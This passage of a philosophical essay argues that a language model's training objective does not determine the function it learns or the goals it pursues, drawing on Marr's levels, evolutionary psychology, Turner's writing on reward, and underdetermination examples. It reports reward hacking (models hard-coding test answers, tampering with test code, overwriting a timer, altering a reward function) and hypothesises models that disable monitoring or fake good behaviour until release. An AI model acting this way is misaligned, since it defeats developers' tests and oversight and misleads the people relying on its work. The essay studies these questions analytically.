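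Davies and Khakzar believe that researchers can now do better. They sort the available methods into those for finding what a network represents and those for finding the operations it performs. Both kinds describe a network at Marr's middle level. For the top level, they refer to the "desired transformation from inputs to outputs". This is presumably the transformation the designer wants, and the trained network may compute a different one.

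Hamrick and Mohamed point out that a researcher can apply the levels to any part of a larger system, and they treat DQN's visual network as a system of its own. But their computational-level description gives the job of vision modules in general, which is to turn images into a compact representation that stays the same when objects move. They note that this would be wrong for tasks that involve locating objects. Breakout is surely such a task, since a player who ignored the ball's position would keep missing it. A DQN that plays Breakout well must therefore compute something other than this general function, and we would have to study it to learn what.

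### What the function is and why it suits its task

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret Marr. If the trained model needs its own computational-level description, what that description includes depends partly on which interpretation we accept.

The philosopher Frances Egan argues in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms* that the computational level specifies the mathematical function a system computes. A Tunisian desert ant, for example, finds its way home by computing the vector from its current position to its nest. This description answers what Egan calls a "what-question", and it would apply equally well to a device that computed the same function in a different environment for a different purpose. To explain why the ant succeeds, a theorist therefore has to add facts about its normal surroundings. Egan doesn't think that every mathematical regularity counts as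 computing, since the planets move according to Kepler's laws without computing them.

On Egan's reading, the computational-level description of a language model specifies the learned function, f_θ, and excludes the training objective. Step 3 is then false, because the objective and the learned function take different kinds of input.

But we can't satisfy Egan just by identifying f_θ. Her explanations work because people already understand the functions in them. When a researcher realises that a brain circuit is an integrator, they can make sense of a confusing collection of inputs and outputs and predict cases that nobody has observed. Nobody can yet describe the whole function of a large language model as briefly and informatively.

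*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes a related complaint about research on human language. Surprisal is the same quantity as the training loss, measured on a single word. Researchers often take surprisal values from whichever model best fits their data on human behaviour. The paper argues that they have then picked a particular algorithmic implementation, and that its values are hard to integrate into a computational-level description. To decide whether a model can serve as such a description, researchers would at least have to understand what its calculations encode between input and output, and being able to run the model on any sentence does not give them that understanding.

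Egan also argues that a computational description sets a standard of correctness. A pocket calculator that has fallen into water may give the wrong sum, and we can call it wrong only because we take the calculator to be an adding device. Two systems therefore have two standards. When GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own", it made an error by the standard of its training objective, but it had not malfunctioned, because its weights give "own" for that input. If the software was set to pick the most probable word, a copy of GPT-4 that wrote "owl" there would have been faulty by the standard of the learned function.

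Shagrir and Bechtel think that Egan describes the "what" very well but neglects the "why". Their main example is how we match what our two eyes see. If each eye registers four similar dots, any dot in the left eye could pair with any dot in the right, so there are 16 possible pairs, and only 4 are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that the visual system computes a pairing that meets two conditions. Each dot matches at most one dot in the other image, and the slight difference in position between paired dots, which depends on distance, varies smoothly almost everywhere.

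Such a pairing is right because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and most objects have fairly smooth surfaces, not because of anything in the two images. Shagrir and Bechtel ask us to imagine a world of spiky objects. A brain there could perform the same calculation, if any pairing met the conditions, but there would be no reason to expect the matches to be correct.

On this reading, the training objective has a place in the description of a trained model. It helps specify what the function is suited to, which is predicting text of the kind found in training, and facts about such text explain why the function succeeds. For example, an induction head improves prediction because a phrase that has occurred once in a document often occurs there again. A strong preference for ordinary sentences improves prediction because most sentences are ordinary. Odd sentences in code are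 like the spiky objects, in that the model computes the same function on them but the facts that made the function a good one no longer hold.

So the training objective can contribute to the "why" on Shagrir and Bechtel's reading, but not on Egan's. It doesn't supply the "what" on either reading. Even its contribution to the "why" depends on the task. Someone who asks a model for legal advice needs a function that suits legal advice, and a low loss on internet text is at most indirect evidence that the model computes one.

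Shagrir and Bechtel still offer some support to a defender of the inference. They think it would be practically impossible to work out a brain's function from its neurons, and they recommend working it out from the demands of the environment. McCoy and colleagues took a similar approach with next-word prediction. But Shagrir and Bechtel also criticise Marr for settling such questions by reflection alone. They say that researchers have to investigate the demands empirically and often revise their account of the task once they study the mechanism. For instance, Marr treated object recognition as the job of vision, but later work found a separate stream of visual processing that seems to serve action. The training objective is a good source of hypotheses about what a model computes, but those hypotheses need testing like any others.

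### Doubts about the levels, and the appeal of the recipe

All of this assumes that Marr's levels are worth keeping. Jonathan Pillow, a neuroscientist who used to teach them with enthusiasm, doubts this in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024). He now thinks that the levels flatter people who work at the top one, that biological systems don't separate into them, and that the division into three is arbitrary.

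Pillow's evidence is partly historical. Starting from the problem worked well for explaining how we locate a sound with two ears. Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism for this in 1948, long before anyone had found such a circuit. The approach worked badly for object recognition, where Marr's own proposals turned out to be dead ends and networks trained on large datasets overtook them. Pillow doesn't think those networks fit neatly into Marr's levels. For example, many neuroscientists model the brain with recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, and he thinks one could argue for putting them at any of the three levels.

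We can clear up some of this confusion by asking whether a researcher is describing how a network learns or what it does afterwards. But Pillow's point about separation still applies. He says a network's architecture and learning rule are often fundamental to what it can compute, so nobody can work out its function from the problem alone. This is an objection to step 3 as much as to Marr. Pillow prefers to divide models into normative ones, which say what would be optimal by some standard, and descriptive ones, which try to capture the structure in data. In those terms, the inference uses a normative model of training as a descriptive model of the network.

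Other researchers accept that trained networks are hard to describe and conclude that we should describe the objective, data, architecture and learning rule instead. *Beyond the reducing valve* mentions a research programme in which neuroscientists vary these four things and compare the resulting networks with brains and behaviour. The approach is attractive because a programmer can use under a hundred lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Poggio remarked that one could even call a description of the learning algorithms and their assumptions "deeper and more useful" than the details of what a system learns. Engineers had built machines that recognise objects without understanding how the machines do it, and some researchers consider an explanation at the level of learning sufficient. Poggio called this view an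 oversimplification, though close to the truth, and held that full understanding requires all the levels.

The training recipe does help answer many questions. We can use it to explain why language models as a group do worse on rare tasks, to predict what would probably change if developers added more computer code to the training text, or to build a better model. Even here the recipe has limits as an explanation, because a system's properties are only weak evidence of the recipe that produced them. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well, so a good match with the brain doesn't tell us which recipe the brain uses.

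The recipe view fails when the question is about one particular model. Suppose a company wants to know whether the model it is about to release would hide its mistakes in an untested situation. The recipe that is short enough for us to understand is the same for every model that this kind of training might have produced. To single out the company's model, we would have to add the starting weights, every training text and the order of the texts. This full recipe does determine the final weights, if the computers round numbers identically each time. But following it would only give the company a second copy of the model, which it would know no more about than the original. Marr, in a passage that Pillow quotes, complained about programs of this sort, where the only way to find out how they handle a case is to run them.

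*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) makes a similar point using artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the full training history. The paper still raises the question of what it would mean to understand how such a network computes. That question would already be settled if knowing the training recipe were all the understanding worth having.

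A training objective would not describe what a network computes even if the network had no description shorter than its weights. Someone who explains networks by their training recipes could answer that, in that case, there might be nothing more to find. This could be true for much of what a large language model does, but it would be a discovery about the model. It also isn't true of every network. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a network's internal complexity typically falls when it groks, as if it had discarded its memorised examples and kept something more compact. After that change there is a shorter description to look for, and the training recipe doesn't contain it, because the recipe has stayed the same since the run began.

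## Whether a selection process fixes what its product aims at

A defender of the inference could give up step 3 and still keep step 4. Even if the training objective describes the learning process and not the network, that process produced the network's weights by keeping changes that lowered the loss or raised the reward. Perhaps a system takes on the aim of the process that selected it. A network selected for high reward would then pursue reward, whatever function it computes.

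We can test this principle in biology, because natural selection has produced many systems that pursue goals. The best defence of inferring a thing's purpose from its history of selection is also a theory about biology, which philosophers developed to explain why the purpose of a heart is to pump blood.

### The argument from evolution

The argument against the principle has three premises and two conclusions:

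1. Natural selection shaped animals by preserving traits that led to more surviving descendants.
2. Animals mostly pursue other things, and some people choose to have no descendants at all.
3. So a process that selects for one thing can produce a system that pursues another.
4. Training a neural network is also a process of selection, for low loss or high reward.
5. So a model that training selected in this way may pursue something other than low loss or high reward.

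Premise 2 needs the most support. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe individual organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because it helped organisms to reproduce, and fitness is, roughly, success in passing on inherited traits through offspring and other relatives. Selection produced these mechanisms over many generations, but it does not directly determine an animal's individual choices, which depend on the animal's mechanisms and surroundings.

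Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Susan, who salts her eggs. They would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it matched the body's needs to the salt available in the Pleistocene, when our ancestors were hunter-gatherers. Someone who thinks people maximise fitness would instead ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. But Susan would still like salt even if it did her no good today.

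Tooby and Cosmides accept that some of these mechanisms work by seeking goals, but they expect the goals to be things like staying warm or protecting an infant, which tended to lead to descendants. Hunger and curiosity fit this pattern. A hungry person would still want food after learning that eating it would not affect the size of their family.

Some biologists have disagreed. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) quotes Robin Dunbar's suggestion that the varied social strategies within a species all express one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". A critic can also object that an organism can both execute adaptations and maximise fitness, just as a chess program only executes instructions but we still say that it is trying to win.

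We can test both objections by looking at behaviour in new circumstances. A chess program in a position that nobody has played before will still look for moves that help it to win. Tooby and Cosmides argue that animals' behaviour, by contrast, promotes fitness only to the extent that present conditions happen to resemble past ones. People who use contraception still have the desires that once led to children but avoid having children, so they don't seem to be pursuing descendants.

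Tooby and Cosmides call it a "seductive error" to conflate the evolutionary process with the psychological mechanism and so attribute evolution's "goal" to the organism. They blame our fondness for explaining things by purposes. Even physicists say that a muon "wants" to decay, which is harmless unless someone takes it literally. Step 4 of the inference similarly treats the goal of training as the goal of the model.

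### Where the analogy is weak

The blogger Scott Alexander applied this argument to language models in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He describes the human brain as the product of nested optimisation, in which evolution shaped the genome and the genome builds a brain that learns for itself. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when those predictions are wrong.

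People whose brains developed in this way do not think about reproduction or predicting their sensations while they do arithmetic; they follow steps such as carrying the one. So Alexander sees no reason to expect a language model's internal processing to be about predicting tokens. His example of selection producing behaviour that defeats its own "purpose" is a monk who takes a vow of celibacy. Evolution optimised the monk's brain for reproduction, but he lives in conditions far from those that shaped it.

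Alexander admits that the comparison between reproduction and next-token prediction is "slightly off" because it mixes two levels of optimisation. In his scheme, the AI company corresponds to evolution, its profits correspond to reproduction, and next-token prediction corresponds to humans' prediction of sensations.

This correction weakens the argument more than Alexander suggests. His more vivid example, the monk, belongs to the less accurate comparison. It is good evidence that people don't pursue reproduction, but it is no evidence about whether brains pursue accurate prediction. For the claim about brains, he relies mostly on the fact that we don't feel as if we are predicting anything. But we don't feel most of what our brains do, and predictive coding is itself a theory that might be wrong.

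The monk's vow also has causes other than genes, since he learned about celibacy from a religion. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on predicting what AI systems will want, attributes a huge amount of human motivation to cultural evolution rather than to selection in the ancestral environment. The monk's case shows that later influences can redirect what selection built, which is a different failure from selection building the wrong thing at the start.

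Animals and language models also differ in what they could aim at. Tooby and Cosmides think that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. An animal can't observe how many great-grandchildren a meal will bring, and for nearly all of human history nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. If this is why animals don't pursue fitness, it gives no reason to think a language model won't pursue reward, because a computer can calculate a reward within seconds and language models have read a great deal about rewards.

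The analogy still refutes the general principle, because one clear counterexample shows that "selected for X" does not imply "pursues X". But it does not show how often something selected for X fails to pursue X, or whether this happens in a given model. Predicting that trained models will not pursue reward requires evidence about training.

### Learned objectives and the role of reward

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced machine-learning terms for the distinction in step 3. It calls the training process the base optimiser and its loss or reward the base objective. Training may produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for one that scores well by some standard represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal standard the mesa-objective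 ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). If the mesa-objective and the base objective favour the same actions on the training distribution, the network will do well in training even if the two objectives differ.

These terms apply only to a network that contains such a search. A network might instead have many habits that each helped in training, but no single objective. Such a network could still steer towards particular outcomes, and so have goals.

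Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, criticised the use of "objective" for the training signal itself in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His point is easiest to see in the simplest form of the methods he had in mind, called policy gradients. After the network takes an action a in a situation s, training changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

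where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action, α is the step size and R is the reward. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more probable. Suppose that log π rises by 0.3 per unit of increase in one weight, the step size is 0.01 and the reward is 2. The update then adds 0.006 to that weight. A reward of zero would leave it unchanged.

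In this formula, the reward sets the size of the change to the weights. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input, represent it or predict it. Turner therefore suggests using the term "cognition-updater" instead, since "reward" makes us think of something pleasant that the system wants.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and that computation probably concerned rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Turner asks why it would, since training has never reinforced thoughts about getting the button pressed. A robot that cares about tidying might avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into a system that cares about buttons.

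Turner also answers the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for reward. Suppose a system gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. He also appeals to evolution, but says this leaves open whether reinforcement learning actually produces reward-seekers.

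Theorems guarantee that some learning methods will find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner argues that these theorems assume much more thorough exploration than any real system could survive. A person whose learning satisfied the theorems' assumptions would have to cross the world to take a drug they had never tried, if the drug was rewarding enough.

Turner later added a note limiting the essay's claims to model-free policy gradient methods, in which a network learns to act without learning to predict the consequences. A program that plans by calculating which action will bring the most reward does have reward as its target, because its designers built it that way. Turner also said he hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which is now the most important case.

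Turner has since reviewed the essay because people kept asking him whether "reward hacking" had refuted it. Language models sometimes hard-code the answers a test checks for instead of writing the program they were asked for. Turner calls this specification gaming, or finding an unintended way to produce work that scores well. He distinguishes it from reward optimisation, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. An Anthropic experiment tried to lead a Claude model towards such tampering, and the model altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

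That result supports Turner less than he suggests. A model could write an ordinary, honest program *because* that maximises reward, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. Even if a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", the sentence may only express a goal of doing well.

Turner has also withdrawn one of his original arguments, that a system would develop other values before it learned what reward was. Language models know about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so a thought about reward could occur early and training could strengthen it. They may also have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs always want reward. Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if a published result showed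 a system reliably choosing reward over completing its task when it could have only one, and interfering with the reward signal, without being trained or told to do so.

In the discussion under *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, some readers of the review thought even this was too confident. One argued that OpenAI's o3 seems to want to "solve the task", where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, since o3 will tamper with the code that tests its work. Another found it plausible that AIs would care about reward literally, as people addicted to drugs seem to. A third described a model that was supposed to make a calculation faster and instead overwrote the timer to show zero. Whether this is gaming the task or tampering with the reward depends on whether the timer counts as part of the reward function.

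These readers may be right about o3. But they argue from o3's behavior and from human behavior, and none of them claims that a system must want reward just because it was trained with reward. The disagreement is about what training has produced in particular models, a question that step 4 was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The case for functions fixed by history

The argument from evolution concerns what animals pursue, but many philosophers of biology think that selection still settles what an animal's parts are *for*. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the leading version of this view, the selected-effects theory of function. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, so pumping is the heart's function and the thumping noise it makes is a side effect.

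Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, adopts the view that a feature is an adaptation only if its advantage over the alternatives helped to produce it. This is a stricter test than counting offspring. On this view, a feature that spread by accident has no function, and neither would a quirk that a network kept from its random starting weights, if the quirk never affected the loss.

This approach has the advantage of making functions a matter of historical fact, so they don't depend on anyone's interpretation. It also explains how something can malfunction, since a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood even when it can't pump. Learning, like evolution, can establish functions, which is how Goldstein and Levinstein extend the idea from toads to neural networks. We have better evidence about training than about evolution, because developers can record every update.

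Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use the theory to argue that language models' internal states can be about the world and not only about text. They require that a state carry information about something in the world and that it was selected because it carried that information. Edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex meet both conditions. When an optical illusion makes these cells respond to an edge that isn't there, they misrepresent the scene, because their function is to detect real edges.

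Language models easily meet the condition about information, since people who live in the world wrote their training text. Selection is harder to establish. The philosopher Patrick Butlin had already asked whether training relates a model's states to things in the world or only to words. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer with an imaginary case of post-training in which judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one. Developers then use direct preference optimisation to make the chosen answers more probable. Internal states that track the facts help the model produce those answers, so training strengthens these states because they track the facts.

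They argue more tentatively that pretraining can do this too, at least in narrow domains. Their example is the network trained on Othello moves. When researchers changed its internal record of a square from "yours" to "mine", its predictions changed to match the altered board. The record helps the network predict legal moves, so on the selected-effects theory the record's function is to track the board.

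A defender of step 4 can build on this by arguing that whatever internal states drive a model's choices survived training because the resulting actions earned reward. The function of those states is therefore to lead to reward, and if a system's goal is the function of the states that drive it, the model's goal is reward. This argument doesn't require the model to think about reward, so Turner's point that training never reinforced such thoughts can't refute it.

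Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is next-token prediction, from ultimate functions such as describing the world accurately, which the model serves by predicting tokens. The Othello model's internal record has the function of tracking the board, which the training objective doesn't mention. To discover that function, researchers had to look inside the network and find out which states helped it and how. So even on a theory where a model's history determines its functions, reading the training objective isn't enough to identify them.

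### Having a function without pursuing it

The rescue of step 4 assumes that what a system's states are for is also what the system pursues. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a case that shows why this is wrong. A computer assigns random starting weights to a new language model, and by coincidence they exactly match those of a fully trained one. They call this model Swamp LLM, after a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and creates a perfect copy of a man. They hold that the model's internal states have no functions and represent nothing, because training never selected them for anything.

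This is a reasonable claim about functions. But Swamp LLM would behave exactly like its trained twin, because both have the same weights. If the trained model would disable a monitoring program to finish a task, but would use another method when that worked better, so would Swamp LLM. In the sense that matters for safety, they have the same goals despite their different histories and functions.

In a less extreme version, a model that has only been pretrained happens to have the same weights as one that has also been post-trained. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some states would be about the world in one model and not in the other. Again, no behavioural test could tell the models apart. The selected-effects theory wasn't meant to predict behaviour, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they aren't claiming language models have minds.

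The same gap exists in biology. Sexual desire exists because it led to children, so producing children is its function even in a couple who avoid having them. We can use that function to judge whether the desire is working properly, but we learn what the couple pursue from how their behaviour changes when their options change. Similarly, a company could prove that the function of a model's internal states is to earn reward and still not know what the model would do once the reward stopped.

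### Several functions from one history

A history of selection can also leave a trait's function unclear. The standard example is the frog, whose eyes contain cells that respond to small, dark, moving things and make it snap out its tongue. In a pond this usually gets the frog a fly, but in a laboratory it will snap just as readily at a small dark pellet. It is unclear whether snapping at the pellet is a mistake, because the cells' function could be to detect flies or to detect small, dark, moving things.

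Suppose a frog snaps at a small, dark, moving thing that isn't a fly. Its visual state is in error if the state's function is to detect flies, but not if the function is to detect small, dark, moving things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't settle which description is right, because nearly every small, dark thing that moved near the frog's ancestors was a fly, so a frog with either kind of detector would have eaten equally well.

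Looking at causes, as Symons recommends, eliminates some candidates, such as the thumping of a heart, which never helped to circulate blood. But it doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties of the fly were part of the cause. The fly set off the cells because it was small, dark and moving, and it benefited the frog because it was food. Millikan emphasises the benefit and takes the frog's state to be about frog food, while Neander emphasises what the visual system responds to and takes the state to be about something small, dark and moving. They agree about how the frog evolved and what it will do when it sees a pellet, but disagree about whether it is making a mistake.

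Coelho Mollo and Millière mention this worry only in a footnote, where they call it misguided once we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. They may be right for their purposes, since the frog's state is about something in the world on either reading. But the problem also arises in practice, in their own example of post-training. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of answers, choosing the more truthful answer in 95 and a plausible falsehood in the other 5. Training makes the chosen answer more probable in all 100 cases. A state that tracks the truth would favour the chosen answer in 95 cases, while a state that tracks what the judges will believe would favour it in all 100.

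We could describe the resulting state as tracking the truth with a slight distortion from training, or as perfectly tracking what the people judging it will believe. Unlike Millikan and Neander's disagreement, the choice between these descriptions may concern what the system will do. A model that tracks the truth should correct a user who believes something false, while one that tracks what people will believe might agree with the user. If both states would have earned nearly the same score, we can't determine from the training record which one the network acquired.

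There may also be candidates we haven't thought of. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states could be partly or wholly "alien", because the model may track features that matter for prediction or reward but don't correspond to any human concept. A network may not sort answers into "true" and "convincing", just as a frog's eye doesn't sort insects into species.

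The same uncertainty applies to goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of system that strong selection for reward could favour. One wants reward, or the influence that comes with being selected. Another has an unrelated long-term aim and earns reward so that its developers will release it. A third has a mixture of narrower motives that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user and passing the tests. If each performed as well as it could, all three would behave identically in training and earn the same reward. After release, the second might try to disable its developers' oversight, while the third would probably go on flattering people.

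## Why the objective does not determine the learned function

Several functions can fit everything that happened in training equally well but give different outputs on other inputs, and the training objective doesn't determine which of them the network has learned. As a result, we often can't predict what a trained network will do on inputs outside its training. With a frog, biologists can at least predict that it will snap at a pellet, though they may disagree about how to describe the snapping. A cash register that learns from examples can show how this problem arises.

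### A learned cash register

Suppose an engineer collects thousands of old bills, each for two items priced between 0 and 50, and trains a network to predict the total. The loss is the squared difference between the network's answer and the total on the bill. The loss reaches zero by the end of training, so the engineer concludes that the network adds.

A network with zero loss on the collection of bills may compute a + b, the sum of the two prices. It may instead compute min(a + b, 100), the sum capped at 100, because no bill in the collection comes to more than 100. For items priced at 70 and 60, the first function gives 130 and the second gives 100.

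Only addition satisfies Marr's four constraints on fair billing at every price. Suppose a register caps totals at 100, and a customer pays 100 for two items priced at 70 and 60. If the customer then returns the second item and gets 60 back, they have paid 40 for an item priced at 70. This never happens when totals are 100 or less, so an inspector who checked the constraints only on those bills would approve both the capped register and one that adds.

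Both functions are easy to build from ordinary network parts. Many networks contain units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. If we write this operation as relu and the sum of the two prices as s, a small network could compute

output = relu(s) − w · relu(s − 100)

where w is a weight that training can adjust. With w at 0 the network adds, and with w at 1 it stops at 100. With w at 2 it would charge 70 for the items at 70 and 60, because 130 − 2 × 30 = 70. On the engineer's bills, s − 100 is never positive, so the second unit outputs zero and w has no effect. The loss is zero whatever w is, and so is the gradient for w. Gradient descent therefore leaves w at the random value it had before training began, and that value determines what the register charges for large purchases.

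The available facts here fit several incompatible descriptions, which philosophers call underdetermination. The engineer can resolve this case by adding larger bills, but only if they think to do so, and the new collection will also have a largest bill. A language model can receive any text as input, and nobody can list everything its training data leaves out.

### What a perfect predictor would compute

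A defender of the inference could object that a language model isn't like this register, because its training text is so varied that few functions could predict all of it well. The mathematics of the loss partly supports this objection.

Write p(y | x) for the probability that token y really does follow text x in the training distribution. The expected loss R(θ) then splits into two parts:

R(θ) = E[ H(p) ] + E[ KL(p ‖ f_θ) ]

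Here E stands for the average over texts x. The two quantities inside the brackets are

H(p) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

KL(p ‖ f_θ) = Σ p(y | x) log [ p(y | x) / f_θ(y | x) ]

and both sums run over every possible next token. H(p) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. No change to the weights affects it. The second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match exactly.

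In the kettle example, the next word was "stove" 75 per cent of the time and "table" 25 per cent of the time, so the entropy is 0.56. Predicting 50 per cent for each word adds a KL divergence of 0.13 to the loss, and predicting 99 per cent for "stove" and 1 per cent for "table" adds 0.60.

A network with the lowest possible expected loss must give the true next-token probabilities after every text that has nonzero probability in the training distribution. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) point out in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that language models that fitted the distribution perfectly would all end up the same. This is a substantial point in favour of inferring the learned function from the objective. If training achieved a perfect fit, and the training distribution covered every text that anyone would ever type, we could work out the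 learned function from the objective and the data without examining the network.

### Texts with little or no weight

The average in R(θ) weights each text by how often it occurs. If a text never occurs, its KL divergence is multiplied by zero, so the network can make any predictions on it without changing the loss.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this by training networks on simple strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb". Every string followed two rules: it had as many a's as b's, and no a came after a b. They then gave the networks beginnings such as "abaa", which break the second rule and so never occur in training. The networks could still follow the first rule, for example by adding "bb" to make three of each letter. On average, they did this for 43.7 per cent of such beginnings.

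Next, the researchers trained two other versions with an extra term in the loss, one using helpful examples of these odd strings and the other using misleading ones. All three versions reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but differed widely in how often they kept the letters equal. Because of the extra term, the experiment doesn't show which functions ordinary training would produce, but it does show that a network can compute quite different functions at the same minimal loss. Something other than the loss must therefore account for the 43.7 per cent.

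Errors on very rare text barely affect the training loss, even if every text has some tiny probability and a perfect predictor would therefore have to get it right. Suppose that a certain context makes up one in a million of those in the training distribution, and that one word follows it 99 per cent of the time and another word 1 per cent. A network that reverses these probabilities is very wrong in that context. Its KL divergence there is 0.98 × log 99, or about 4.5 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms). Averaged over all contexts, this adds only 4.5 millionths of a nat to the loss.

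If every context were like the kettle sentence, giving "stove" a probability of 75.13 per cent instead of 75 would increase the loss by about as much as the error in the rare context does. Nobody would notice the small error in ordinary use, but a user who typed the rare context would get the wrong answer nearly every time.

Reizinger and colleagues prove a more surprising result of this kind about a model's ability to learn a new task from questions and answers in its prompt. They consider an idealised source of text for which a perfect predictor would have this ability. They show that another predictor can have an arbitrarily small divergence from the perfect one and still give the wrong answer once the list of examples is long enough. Such long lists are so improbable as text that the wrong answers hardly affect the average. The proof gives no reason to expect training to produce the second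 predictor, and real language models do learn from examples, but their low loss alone doesn't explain this ability.

### Finite data and unfinished training

In practice, developers lower the average loss on the texts they have collected, not R(θ) itself. Nearly every long passage occurs only once, even in a very large collection, so the collection contains just one continuation for it. A network gets the lowest loss on the collection by memorising it and giving that one continuation a probability of 100 per cent. Such a network could be useless on new text. Developers want a network that generalises, but the loss on the collected texts doesn't specify how it should do so.

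*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) illustrates the problem of limited data with a standard epidemic model. The model's two unknown quantities are how many people an infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and how many days an infection lasts. Early case numbers determine only the growth rate, which is the first quantity minus the reciprocal of the second.

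In a made-up example, a disease that each patient passes to 0.3 people a day for 10 days grows at a rate of 0.2 per day (0.3 − 1/10), and so does one that each patient passes to 0.7 people a day for 2 days (0.7 − 1/2). The early cases fit both equally well, but at the peak of the epidemic, the first disease would infect about 30 per cent of the population at once and the second about 5 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this kind of epidemic model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on where the search had started.

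Real training also stops before it reaches the minimum, usually because computing time is expensive. Suppose a language model ends up 0.01 nats above the lowest possible loss. It could have small errors everywhere, or it could be perfect almost everywhere and have reversed probabilities in about 2,200 contexts that each occur once in a million and each add 0.0000045 nats to the loss. The loss would be the same in either case, and for any other choice of 2,200 such contexts.

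### The optimum of post-training

Post-training that optimises reward seems to leave more room than prediction does, since a reward says only how good an answer is, not how often the model should give it. The penalty for moving away from a reference model removes some of this freedom. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, p₀(y | x) the reference model's probability for the same answer, and r(x, y) the reward. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

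E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ p₀)

where E is now the average over the model's own answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has a unique optimum:

π*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a blunt one with reward 1 and an evasive one with reward 0, and β is 0.5. If the reference model gives the blunt answer 10 per cent of the time, the formula multiplies 0.10 by exp(2), about 7.39, and leaves the evasive answer's 0.90 unchanged. The blunt answer's new probability is 0.739 / (0.739 + 0.90), or 45 per cent. If the reference model gives the blunt answer only 0.1 per cent of the time, its new probability is 0.7 per cent.

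If two answers earn equal rewards, the best possible training leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. The same reward and penalty can therefore produce a model that is blunt almost half the time or one that is hardly ever blunt, depending on the reference model.

The optimum is still a function of the objective, because the objective includes the reference model. But including it makes the objective much less useful as a description. The objective was appealing because it was short enough to read, whereas the reference model is itself a trained network with perhaps billions of weights. To calculate the optimum for a prompt, we would already have to know what that network does with the prompt.

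The formula's reward and penalty also apply only to prompts that developers use in post-training. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to its reference on other prompts. Training changes weights that the model uses for all prompts, so its answers to those other prompts may change too, and the objective doesn't determine in which direction.

### Equal scores from different functions

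These arguments concern what could happen, but real training might still produce nearly the same function every time. The obvious test is to train several networks the same way and compare them.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer.

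On new examples of the same type as those in training, the copies were almost interchangeable. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1 per cent of the answers. All 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong.

The researchers then used a test set designed to catch a shortcut. In the training data, a sentence usually follows from another if it reuses the same words, so a network can do well by counting shared words. The shortcut fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like these, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would have scored 50. The copies were reasonably consistent in five of the test's six main categories, so most of their behaviour didn't depend on chance. But someone who had seen only the training scores would have had no reason to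 prefer any one copy.

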